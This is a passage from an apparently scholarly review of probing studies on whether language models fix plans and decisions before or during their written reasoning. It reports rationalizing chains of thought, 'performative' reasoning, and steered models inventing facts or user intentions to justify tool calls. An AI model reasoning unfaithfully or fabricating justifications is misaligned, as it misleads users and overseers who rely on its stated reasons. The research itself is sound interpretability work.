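A plan that a probe reads early may predict later tokens badly because the model has since changed it. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) proposes that a model starts with a plan shaped by its general expectations and revises it as it writes. On this account, a human's prompt differs from the text the model tends to produce, which leaves the model uncertain how to continue. As its own output accumulates, the uncertainty falls and the plan stabilises.

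In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B wrote lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. The researchers used 69 lists per model, each with a different starting number, and fitted linear regressions to predict later numbers from hidden states. The fit was much worse for numbers further ahead. For the third number after a comma, the fit improved as the list went on, and the hidden states eventually accounted for almost 80% of the variation in Llama's numbers and nearly all of it in Qwen's.

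The improvement fits the theory, but repetition could also produce it. Both models used greedy decoding, which can lead to a repeating pattern that makes the third number ahead easy to predict from the text. Yan and colleagues don't compare the regressions with a text-only baseline. They also describe no test on lists left out of the fitting, which would help detect overfitting, since each regression at a fixed position had only 69 examples and thousands of input values.

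To test for false first steps directly, the second experiment gave the models 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had them continue the sequence. Llama's first number averaged −1.9 when the true mean was 10, and 43.7 when it was 50. Later numbers mostly moved close to the correct mean, sometimes after overshooting it. Yan and colleagues then gave each model only the 64 numbers it had generated and asked for more. This time, the first number differed significantly from the true mean in four of seven conditions for Llama, down from six, and in two for Qwen, down from four.

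A direct comparison of the two rounds gives weaker support. Qwen's first numbers did not differ significantly between rounds in any condition. Llama's differed in five conditions but moved closer to the true mean in only three. The experiment shows that the models' first outputs were biased and that they later corrected the bias, which is a reason to doubt that early choices are settled. But it measured only the numbers the models wrote, so it does not show that their hidden states first contained one plan and then another.

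### A topic is not a third action

The short and long horizons can all be correct because their targets require very different amounts of information. Whether a coming event changes a relationship is a yes-or-no question, so one bit is enough. Picking one of four animals takes at most two bits. Future Lens tried to identify exact tokens up to four positions ahead, and identifying one token in GPT-J's vocabulary of 50,400 can take almost 16 bits. A hidden state may therefore contain the one bit about an event hundreds of tokens away but very little information about the words that will describe it.

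A successful long-range prediction may reveal little about a particular choice. In the three-block puzzle, a probe might correctly predict before the first action that the plan will have four lines, that it will be about blocks, and that the third line will begin with "pick up". These predictions all follow from the form of the task and don't determine whether the third line will continue with "red" or "yellow". The probe could make them from the model's hidden states even if the model had not compared the two.

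A long horizon in regular text need not mean much planning, because tokens in a fixed pattern are predictable at a distance whatever the model has worked out. Parity most clearly separates following a pattern from planning, since its reasoning follows a pattern but its answer depends on every digit. A study of agents could similarly score the predictable parts of an action, such as the format of a command, separately from the parts that involve a choice, such as which file to delete.

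## Has the model already chosen before it writes out its reasoning?

If a model has already chosen before it starts its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes may justify the choice without explaining why the model made it. Researchers have tested this on choices with only a few possible outcomes, such as whether to call a tool, whether to speak, or which of four options to pick. Probes predicted some of these choices before the first word of reasoning, and others only at the end of the reasoning.

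### Tool calls predicted before any reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that models choose early. They recorded the hidden states of two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, while the models handled requests that might or might not need a tool. Their main benchmark, When2Call, gives a model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The model can call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it can't help. They built a second benchmark from BFCL, a public test of tool use, by combining simple requests that a listed tool can fulfil with requests that no listed tool fits. Linear probes on these hidden states predicted whether the model would call a tool.

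The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model called a tool than to a random case in which it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Just before the first token of reasoning, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations.

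The probes did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered and were almost perfect by its end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. In more than 80% of cases, the probes' prediction from before the reasoning matched their prediction at its end.

But probe accuracy can also dip when the information available to the model has not changed. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. Their probes recovered the hinted option well at the start of the reasoning, barely above chance in the middle, and well again near the end. The hint stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model could retrieve it through attention at any time. The low accuracy in the middle therefore shows only that the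 single hidden state being probed did not hold the hint in a form the probe could read.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also found evidence of early choice. Before the model began reasoning, their probes predicted whether the hint would change its answer. The probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the whole chain of thought. The researchers excluded cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint. However, a hint probably has the most effect when the model is unsure, so the probes may have detected uncertainty rather than a choice the model had already made.

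The tool-call result has a similar weakness. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, and their prompts can reveal the decision. If the list of tools is empty, for instance, a reader can predict from the text alone that the model won't call one.

### Steering the decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues then tested whether the model uses what the probe reads. They averaged the hidden states just before the reasoning over the cases that ended in a tool call, did the same for the other cases, and subtracted one average from the other:

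steering direction = average with tool call − average without tool call

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × steering direction

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away. For each combination of model, benchmark and direction, they steered 100 requests that they had not used to compute the direction, and counted how often the decision flipped. They give the overall range as 7% to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. With reasoning switched on, the strongest steering had these effects:

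| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Weaker steering flipped fewer decisions, as few as 3% for GLM. As a control, the researchers steered the models with a direction of similar size taken from true-or-false logic problems. This flipped no decisions, so the effect does not come merely from disturbing the hidden states.

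The result is good evidence that the direction influences tool calls, but weaker evidence that the model chooses before it reasons, because the researchers kept adding the direction while the model read the prompt, reasoned and announced its decision. The steering could have worked entirely through its effect on the reasoning. A comparison with reasoning switched off supports this explanation, since the strongest steering then induced a tool call in 29% of Qwen3-4B's When2Call cases, less than half the rate with reasoning. If the model had chosen before it began to reason, it is not obvious why reasoning would make the choice so much easier to change.

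A stricter test would steer only the last hidden state before the reasoning and leave the model alone afterwards.

### Reasoning that justifies the flip

When steered, the models often wrote text defending the new decision. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play music. With steering, it notes the same mismatch, then concludes that the right action is to set the volume to 100.

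Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare the steered and unsteered responses and sort each pair into one of six categories. Among the cases where steering flipped Qwen3-4B's decision to a tool call on When2Call, the judges agreed on the category for 58. In 53 of these, the steered response invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it with a weak argument.

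Steering away from tool calls produced less confident text. Of the 27 flips on which the judges agreed for the same model and benchmark, 18 showed prolonged hesitation. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched for one immediately. Under steering, it wrote almost three times as much reasoning, much of it about whether the search needed a state as well as a city. It then asked the user for more details.

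These examples show that a model can write fluent reasoning that leaves out a cause of its choice, but not that its ordinary reasoning is a justification after the fact. The steering acted on every token of the reasoning, so it would have been surprising if the text had consistently argued against the steered direction.

### Needing a tool and deciding to call one

A model can call a tool it doesn't need, so a probe that predicts whether the model needs a tool may not predict whether it will call one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied need in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They built 18 small environments with tasks that range from easy to practically impossible without a tool. For example, a model might have to multiply two short numbers or two in the trillions, or give the capital of France or a fact about an invented country. They first had each model answer without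 tools. If it failed a task, they labelled that task as needing a tool for that model.

A linear probe read the hidden states of all layers at the last token of the prompt and predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. The difficulty levels alone don't explain this, since the AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96 within each level. (The type of task could still explain part of it.)

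The models' tool calls did not follow the need that the probe detected. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, although both could solve most of these tasks directly. If a model calls a search tool to find the capital of France, a good probe for need should predict "no tool" and a good probe for the decision should predict "tool". The study's title refers to information about need. Esakkiraja and colleagues looked for information about the decision, but their result could partly rest on need, because the two often coincide.

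Sun and colleagues used their probe's predictions to choose the first sentence of each response. If the probe predicted that the model could manage without a tool, they started the response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, they started it with a sentence saying that a tool was needed. On average, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. One sentence after the prompt was enough to change many decisions, which counts against the idea that the models had already settled them by the end of the prompt. Llama models partly ignored the sentence, and the researchers had to force the format of the response to control them.

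### A decision readable only at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a much later choice. In their task, an assistant follows a group conversation and must decide at a given point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is useful when, for example, someone has stated a wrong fact or used a term that the others may not understand. The model was Qwen3-8B, which can decide either directly or after reasoning. Mendi and Bent trained linear probes to predict its decision and compared them with a text-only baseline, a classifier that used weighted word counts from the conversation:

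| Point in the reasoning | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|
| Before the first token | 0.664 |
| After 25%, 50% and 75% | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| At the end | 0.976 |
| Text-only baseline | 0.631 |

For three quarters of the reasoning, the probes did no better than word counts, within the margin of error. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late in the reasoning rather than gradually.

They also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe at the end of that version's prompt had an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.621 for the text-only baseline, so the method can find a decision in a hidden state. But the fine-tuned version has to write its decision as the next token, and a decision stored for use hundreds of tokens later might be represented differently.

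The 0.976 at the end is also hard to interpret. By then, the model may already have written what the assistant should do, while the text-only baseline uses only the conversation. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at the end may recover information from the explanation the model has just written. A second baseline that also uses the reasoning would show whether the hidden state adds anything beyond the text.

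The early hidden states did contain relevant information. Probes could identify which of five kinds of help the conversation called for with 51% accuracy before the reasoning and 34% at its end. Chance is 20%, and probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 29%. The hidden states seem to encode the kind of situation before there is any readable sign of what the model will do. The early reasoning also affects the decision. Cutting off the second half of the reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed more, by a modest but reliable amount.

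The evidence for the flat stretch comes from only 196 examples, four points in the reasoning and three-line contexts. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond the text-only baseline, so they do not claim that the result holds everywhere.

One of their controls is directly relevant to the tool-call study. Their data mixed conversations from different sources, so a probe could seem to predict the decision by detecting the source. When they compared only examples of the same kind, the early AUROC fell close to the text-only baseline. The BFCL benchmark that Esakkiraja and colleagues built also combines two collections, one in which a tool fits and one in which none does, so a probe that only detected the collection would score well on it. This is less of a concern for When2Call, which is a single benchmark, but its prompts can still reveal the decision.

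The two studies may also disagree because their tasks differ. It is often clear at once whether a listed tool fits a simple request, but deciding whether to interrupt a conversation requires weighing what has been said, and the model in that study was not good at it.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared easy and hard questions directly. They used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion, and two sets of questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

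- An attention probe read the hidden states of all tokens so far and learned which of them to give more weight.
- In forced answering, the researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the reasoning so far and reported whether it indicated a final answer.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, but the monitor did so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that can already be decoded.

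They measured the difference by how much faster the monitor improved than the probe. For DeepSeek-R1, this gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two benchmarks were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227. Results also differed by model size. On MMLU-Redux, the answer was readable early in the largest DeepSeek model's reasoning, while the probe for a version with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance and improved mainly in the second half.

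The monitor is a weak baseline for how well the final answer can be predicted from the text. Boppana and colleagues let it report that no answer was available yet, to discourage it from solving the question itself. But a predictor that did solve the question would often match DeepSeek-R1's final answer on an easy test, since the model usually gets such questions right. The gap between probe and monitor shows that the reasoning hasn't yet stated an answer, but not how much more the hidden states reveal about that answer than the question does.

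Even when a probe confidently decodes an answer early in the reasoning, the model may not have settled on it. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. At first, the probe's top prediction was the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. Then the reasoning turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

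Changes of mind like this were more common when the probe's confidence was lower. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations occurred in 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues therefore regard such passages as mostly genuine signs of uncertainty. But they found no consistent order between the passages and the shifts in the probe's confidence, so it is unclear whether the passages reflect these shifts or help cause them.

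Their results also depended heavily on the design of the probe. Linear probes that read a single token did little better than chance throughout the reasoning, while attention probes succeeded in the same models. Mendi and Bent used single-token probes, so the flat stretch they found could partly reflect the method.

### Cutting the reasoning after every sentence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering to date the choice more precisely. They cut a chain of thought after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the probability of the answer it favoured. The sentence with the largest rise is the commitment boundary:

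rise at sentence i = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

commitment boundary = the sentence with the largest rise

Suppose the probability is 0.30 without any reasoning and 0.35, 0.40, 0.92 and 0.95 after the first four sentences. The largest rise, 0.52, comes with the third sentence, so that sentence is the boundary.

Every chain of thought has a largest rise, so the evidence for a sudden commitment is the size of that rise. In GPT-OSS-20B on a set of competition mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The model often favoured one or more other answers for a while before the boundary, but after it the forced answer was almost always the final one.

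The boundary's position depended strongly on the model. Gemma-4-26B typically reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The disagreement may partly come from the choice of data, because Scalena and colleagues excluded every case in which the model answered correctly without reasoning. Their study can therefore locate a choice made during the reasoning, but it provides little evidence about choices made earlier.

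To test whether the text after the boundary still matters, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on difficult mathematics problems by up to five:

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. When they changed half the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28% of cases, so the model can still respond to that text. The comparison with changes before the boundary is also uneven, because in those tests the model was given only the altered part of the reasoning, whereas in tests of later changes it could still use the intact reasoning from before the boundary.

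Scalena and colleagues acknowledge a more general limit of forced answering. It measures the answer a model would give if it had to stop, and being forced to answer may itself make the model commit. They also follow one chain of thought at a time and do not sample repeatedly from the boundary, which would show whether the answer is settled there.

### The option a model is about to name

A probe that looks for a model's final answer may instead detect the next word, because a model reasoning about several options writes their names. In the three-block puzzle, a model might write "Starting with red would trap blue, so the first block to move is blue." Just before "red", its hidden state must contain what the model needs to write that word, so a probe that predicts block names could read "red" even though the answer is blue. Just before the final word, the same probe would read "blue", which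 would look like knowledge of the answer even if the probe had only detected the next word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) wrote the preprint *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* in response to studies such as that of Boppana and colleagues. They use "imminent mention" to mean the candidate answer that the model is about to write. To separate the signal for the imminent mention from the signal for the final answer, they trained a probe to predict each, using the same design and the same hidden states.

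Han and colleagues' main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles with several candidates, written so that no surface feature reveals the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them after writing out its reasoning. The researchers kept only the correct solutions in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one, which left 353 cases. In each, they took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, so the candidate it was about to name always differed from its final answer.

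The probes predicted the imminent mention with an accuracy of 0.966 and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.221.

Each figure has its own null, the accuracy that a probe could achieve without the information in question. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The imminent mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would be correct 1/(K − 1) of the time. With five candidates, for example, the two nulls are 0.20 and 0.25. Averaged over the puzzles, they were 0.186 for the final answer and 0.234 for the imminent mention. The gap compares how far each probe exceeds its null:

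gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

On the same task, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.575. The accuracy for Qwen's final answer was so close to its null that it fell well short of the threshold Han and colleagues had set in advance. A weak signal for the final answer crossed that threshold on a larger set of 883 positions, but some of those positions came after the model had named the right answer.

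The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it. Sixteen tokens before its first mention in the conclusion, the accuracy was 0.182. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. Researchers who probed only the position just before the answer could have wrongly concluded that the model had decided earlier. Mendi and Bent's AUROC of 0.976 comes from a similar position, at the end of the reasoning and just before the decision. An upcoming mention is a less plausible explanation for the tool-call probe results, because at the start of the reasoning the model isn't about to write its decision.

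### Planted signals and swapped states

A low accuracy for the final answer could simply mean that the probe is too weak to find it. Han and colleagues checked this by planting a signal. They took the vector that represents the right candidate, added it to each hidden state at a chosen strength, and trained the probe again:

| Planted signal | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.975 |
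| One tenth | 0.317 |
| About one thirtieth | 0.249 |
| None | 0.221 |

The probe could detect a planted signal at a tenth of full strength, and its accuracy on the real hidden states was lower than on even the weakest planted signal. If the hidden states contained the final answer in the planted form, the signal was very weak. The test cannot rule out that the model represents its answer in a different form. In a second, public task, the probe missed the planted signal at a tenth of full strength, so its low accuracy there is harder to interpret.

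Han and colleagues also swapped hidden states within a single chain of thought. They replaced the state just before the model named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement state came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any swap.

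The first result is largely expected, since the state just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write it. The second is more interesting because it suggests that the model, like the probes, can separate the name it is about to write from its final answer. Han and colleagues treat the experiment as exploratory. They ran it after an attempt at steering had failed its own check, changing the answer in none of 400 cases, and they had not decided beforehand how small an effect on the final answer would count as no effect.

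### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues found the opposite order in another setting. This result deserves as much weight as the first. They gave MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on and used an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues, which reads all the preceding tokens. Here they defined the imminent mention as the first option letter to appear in the next 64 tokens. They tested every position in the reasoning where this letter differed from the final answer, in 467 questions not used in training.

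The probes predicted both the final answer and the imminent mention better than their baselines, but the margin was much larger for the final answer. At one of the two layers tested, the margin was 0.628 for the final answer and 0.230 for the imminent mention. The difference between the two was almost the same at the other layer. Han and colleagues had fixed the rules for this test before collecting the data, though two earlier attempts with other models had failed their validity checks.

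The probe could also predict the final answer before the model had named any option, exceeding its baseline by 0.402 at those positions. On the 242 questions that allowed a comparison, its accuracy rose from 0.731 before the first mention of the final answer to 0.900 after it. The probe tracks the model's answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time.

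The direction of the difference is more informative than its size because the second probe's task is harder. The final answer stays the same throughout a chain of thought, while the imminent mention keeps changing. Even always guessing the best single letter for each question would predict the imminent mention correctly only 57.7% of the time. After Han and colleagues adjusted for how much each probe could improve on its baseline, the final-answer probe still did much better.

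The researchers can't say what reverses the order, because the two settings differ in the model, the task, the positions, the probe design, the definition of the imminent mention and the use of the model's built-in reasoning mode. The researchers tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by testing both Qwen models on both tasks with the same method. But on DecisionDepth, the probes for the imminent mention did not train reliably in either model, so half of the comparison is missing.

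In the half that worked, the final answer on MMLU was also easier to read than the imminent mention in Qwen3.5-4B, which had shown the opposite on DecisionDepth. So a difference between the models probably isn't the whole explanation. This result is exploratory, because the researchers changed the rules for it after some of the probes had failed to train.

One plausible cause is that a model has to work out a DecisionDepth puzzle but can often recall the answer to an MMLU question. This matches the contrast that Boppana and colleagues found between hard and easy questions. Another plausible cause is that the DecisionDepth probe read a single hidden state, while the MMLU probe could draw on the whole text so far. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, Han and colleagues limited an attention probe to the last 64 tokens of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning. A quarter of the way through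 the reasoning, the probe predicted the final answer with an accuracy of 0.294, hardly better than the 0.267 from always guessing the most common letter.

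## Could the probe be working out the future by itself?

A probe can predict a later action from facts that determine it, such as the goal of a block puzzle, even if the language model hasn't worked out the action. Researchers have developed several controls to rule this out, but most of them rule out a different error.

### What the text already determines

A transformer computes each hidden state from the text up to that position, so a hidden state can't contain more information about a later action than the text does:

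I(later action; hidden state) ≤ I(later action; text so far)

Here I is mutual information. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds because a fixed computation can lose information its input carries about something else but can't add any.

Suppose three blocks always start side by side on the table, and the goal is one of the six possible towers, all equally likely. The third action is then to pick up the block at the top of the goal tower. Without the prompt, each of the three blocks is equally likely to be the top one, so the uncertainty about the third action is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The prompt states the goal, which removes all of this uncertainty, so a hidden state can carry at most 1.58 bits about the third action.

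The model could reach this maximum by working out the order of the moves and storing "red comes third". It could also reach it by storing a 1 for each block that has another block on top of it in the goal, and a 0 for each block that doesn't. If red is on top, the numbers for red, blue and yellow are 0, 1 and 1. A linear probe can score each colour by the negative of its number. Red then scores 0 and the others −1, so the probe predicts "pick up red". The probe is right on every puzzle, although the hidden state contains nothing about the order of the moves. Mutual information is 1.58 bits in both cases, so it can't show whether the model or the probe did the last step.

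### Should the probe be simple?

Many researchers prefer simple probes because a simple probe can't work out much by itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against this preference. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, and split a probe's average loss into two parts:

average loss = uncertainty that remains given the hidden state + error of the probe

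The error is never negative, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate, even if that probe is complex. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a probe reads off a property or learns the task, because either kind of probe can succeed only if the hidden state contains the information.

The argument also undermines probing as a method. Pimentel and colleagues prove that if no two sentences produce the same hidden states in BERT, a 2018 Google language model, then those states contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of language rather than of BERT. Similarly, for plans, a perfect probe with access to all the hidden states would give a horizon equal to how far ahead the text determines the actions. In a puzzle with only one solution, that is the whole plan.

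Real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's hidden states or fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. In Turkish, 0.23 bits remained with fastText and 0.36 with BERT. Perfect probes could not do worse with BERT, since its hidden states also identify the word. *Internal Planning in Language Models* raises the same objection to probe losses, which can make a computation appear to have created information.

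Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, not only how much there is. Ease also matters more than amount when looking for plans, because a model can act on a stored plan only if its later computation can read it. But the tower example shows that ease of extraction isn't enough to establish that a model has a plan, since a linear probe can find the top block without reading one.

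### Teaching the probe random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test of how much a probe can learn by memorising. They worked with ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer but also computes a vector for each word in context. The real task was to identify parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

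selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 intermediate values | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 intermediate values | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large two-layer probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the probe's intermediate values from 1,000 to 10 raised selectivity and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

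Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorise.

In a study of later steps, the probe may memorise something other than words, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore gave each position a fixed random label. Another shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position. Against this second control, mean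 selectivity in AUROC was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Block puzzles need a similar control because picking up and stacking alternate, so a probe could predict which comes next from the step number alone.

High selectivity does not establish that a hidden state encodes a later action, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, still treats it as a sign that the state encodes the probed property. Suppose a researcher gives each of the six towers a random third action as its control label, and the hidden state still contains only the three numbers for covered blocks. Two towers share each top block, and the probe can't distinguish them. It gets both right when their random labels match, which happens a third of the time, and one right otherwise. Its accuracy therefore averages 67% on the control task, compared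 with 100% on the real task. That gives a selectivity of 33 points, higher than for the linear probe on ELMo, even though the probe works out the third action itself. It can pass because control tasks detect memorisation, whereas this probe has learned a general rule.

Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task with random labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that hidden states can contain the information a control task needs. The random labels depend on the word, which the hidden state helps to identify, so accuracy on the control task doesn't depend on the probe alone.

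A simpler check is to shuffle the labels of all the training examples, which leaves the probe nothing to learn except how common each label is. Han and colleagues used this check when they trained a probe to predict which answer option a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model would mention next. After shuffling, the probe should have been right a third of the time, but it was right 42.6% of the time because models tend to discuss options in order. They therefore didn't use the results from that setting to support their main claim. Shuffling is a good way to catch a baseline that is too low. But it also breaks the link between the text and the later action, so a probe will fail on shuffled labels whether it works out the action from the text or reads a plan the model has already formed.

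### Larger probes and longer codes

If a probe solves the task itself, a larger one should usually do better, so Arghal and colleagues compared decoders of different sizes in their grid study. Han and colleagues did the same with four probes trained to predict a model's final answer from hidden states recorded before it began to reason. On the training puzzles, accuracy rose from 30.0% for the smallest probe to 95.9% for the largest, which had 6.3 million weights. On held-out puzzles, all four scored between 15.7% and 19.3%, close to the 17.6% expected from guessing, because the extra capacity had gone into memorising the training puzzles.

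Equal accuracy at every probe size can also mislead. In the tower example, even a linear probe can find the top block, so a larger probe would do no better, and the comparison would not reveal whether the probe was working out the future by itself.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The measure is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every label. If a shared probe gives the correct label probability p, transmitting that label takes −log₂ p bits. A good probe therefore lets the sender transmit the labels in few bits, but the receiver must also obtain the probe.

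In the online version, the sender transmits a first batch of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch and use it to encode the next one, then retrain it on everything sent so far:

code length = t₁ log₂ K − sum, over later batches, of log₂ p(labels in the batch), using a probe trained on all earlier batches

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch and K the number of possible labels. Suppose there are 40 puzzles with three possible third actions:

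| Batch | Probability of the correct label, fast learner | Cost | Probability of the correct label, slow learner | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.33 (no probe) | 15.8 bits | 0.33 (no probe) | 15.8 bits |
| Next 10 | 0.5 | 10.0 bits | 0.35 | 15.1 bits |
| Last 20 | 0.8 | 6.4 bits | 0.5 | 20.0 bits |
| Total | | 32.3 bits | | 51.0 bits |

Without a probe, encoding all 40 labels would take 63.4 bits. The slow learner might eventually become as accurate as the fast one, but its code would still be longer. A second version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Voita and Titov found that the two versions gave similar results.

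They repeated the experiment with real and random labels on ELMo. In the first layer, a two-layer probe was 97.5% accurate on real labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the variational code was 85,000 bits long for the real labels and 470,000 for the random ones. In the word vectors below the first layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random labels was still much longer. For these word vectors, accuracy was higher on random labels in eight of ten probe designs, but the code for random labels was never shorter.

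Code length comes close to measuring ease of extraction, as Pimentel and colleagues wanted. It penalises a probe that needs many weights or examples to learn to solve puzzles, so it is a better control than accuracy at a single probe size. But the code can also be short because the probe can easily work out the answer itself, and the rule for finding the top of a tower is very easy to learn.

### A network that has learned nothing

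*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses of the time identified brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, probes and other methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

A network with random weights can't have learned to plan, but its hidden states still depend on the text. It also mixes information from different words, which may be enough for a probe. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised all the weights above them, then compared how well probes could identify parts of speech:

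| Source of the vectors | Accuracy | Variational code, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors alone | 91.3% | 483 |
| Random layers above them | 95.7% | 273 |
| Trained layers above them | 97.8% | 209 |

The trained layers improve on the word vectors by 6.5 percentage points, and random layers provide 4.4 of those points. Most of the improvement therefore requires only some mixture of the surrounding words.

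For the block puzzle, a researcher could give the same prompts to a copy of the model with random weights and train a probe on the copy's hidden states to predict the real model's later actions. If this probe did as well as the original, the original result would not be evidence of planning. A better result from the original probe would be harder to interpret, because training may have taught the model to work out the moves or only to store the goal in a form that a probe can read more easily.

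### Giving the text to a rival predictor

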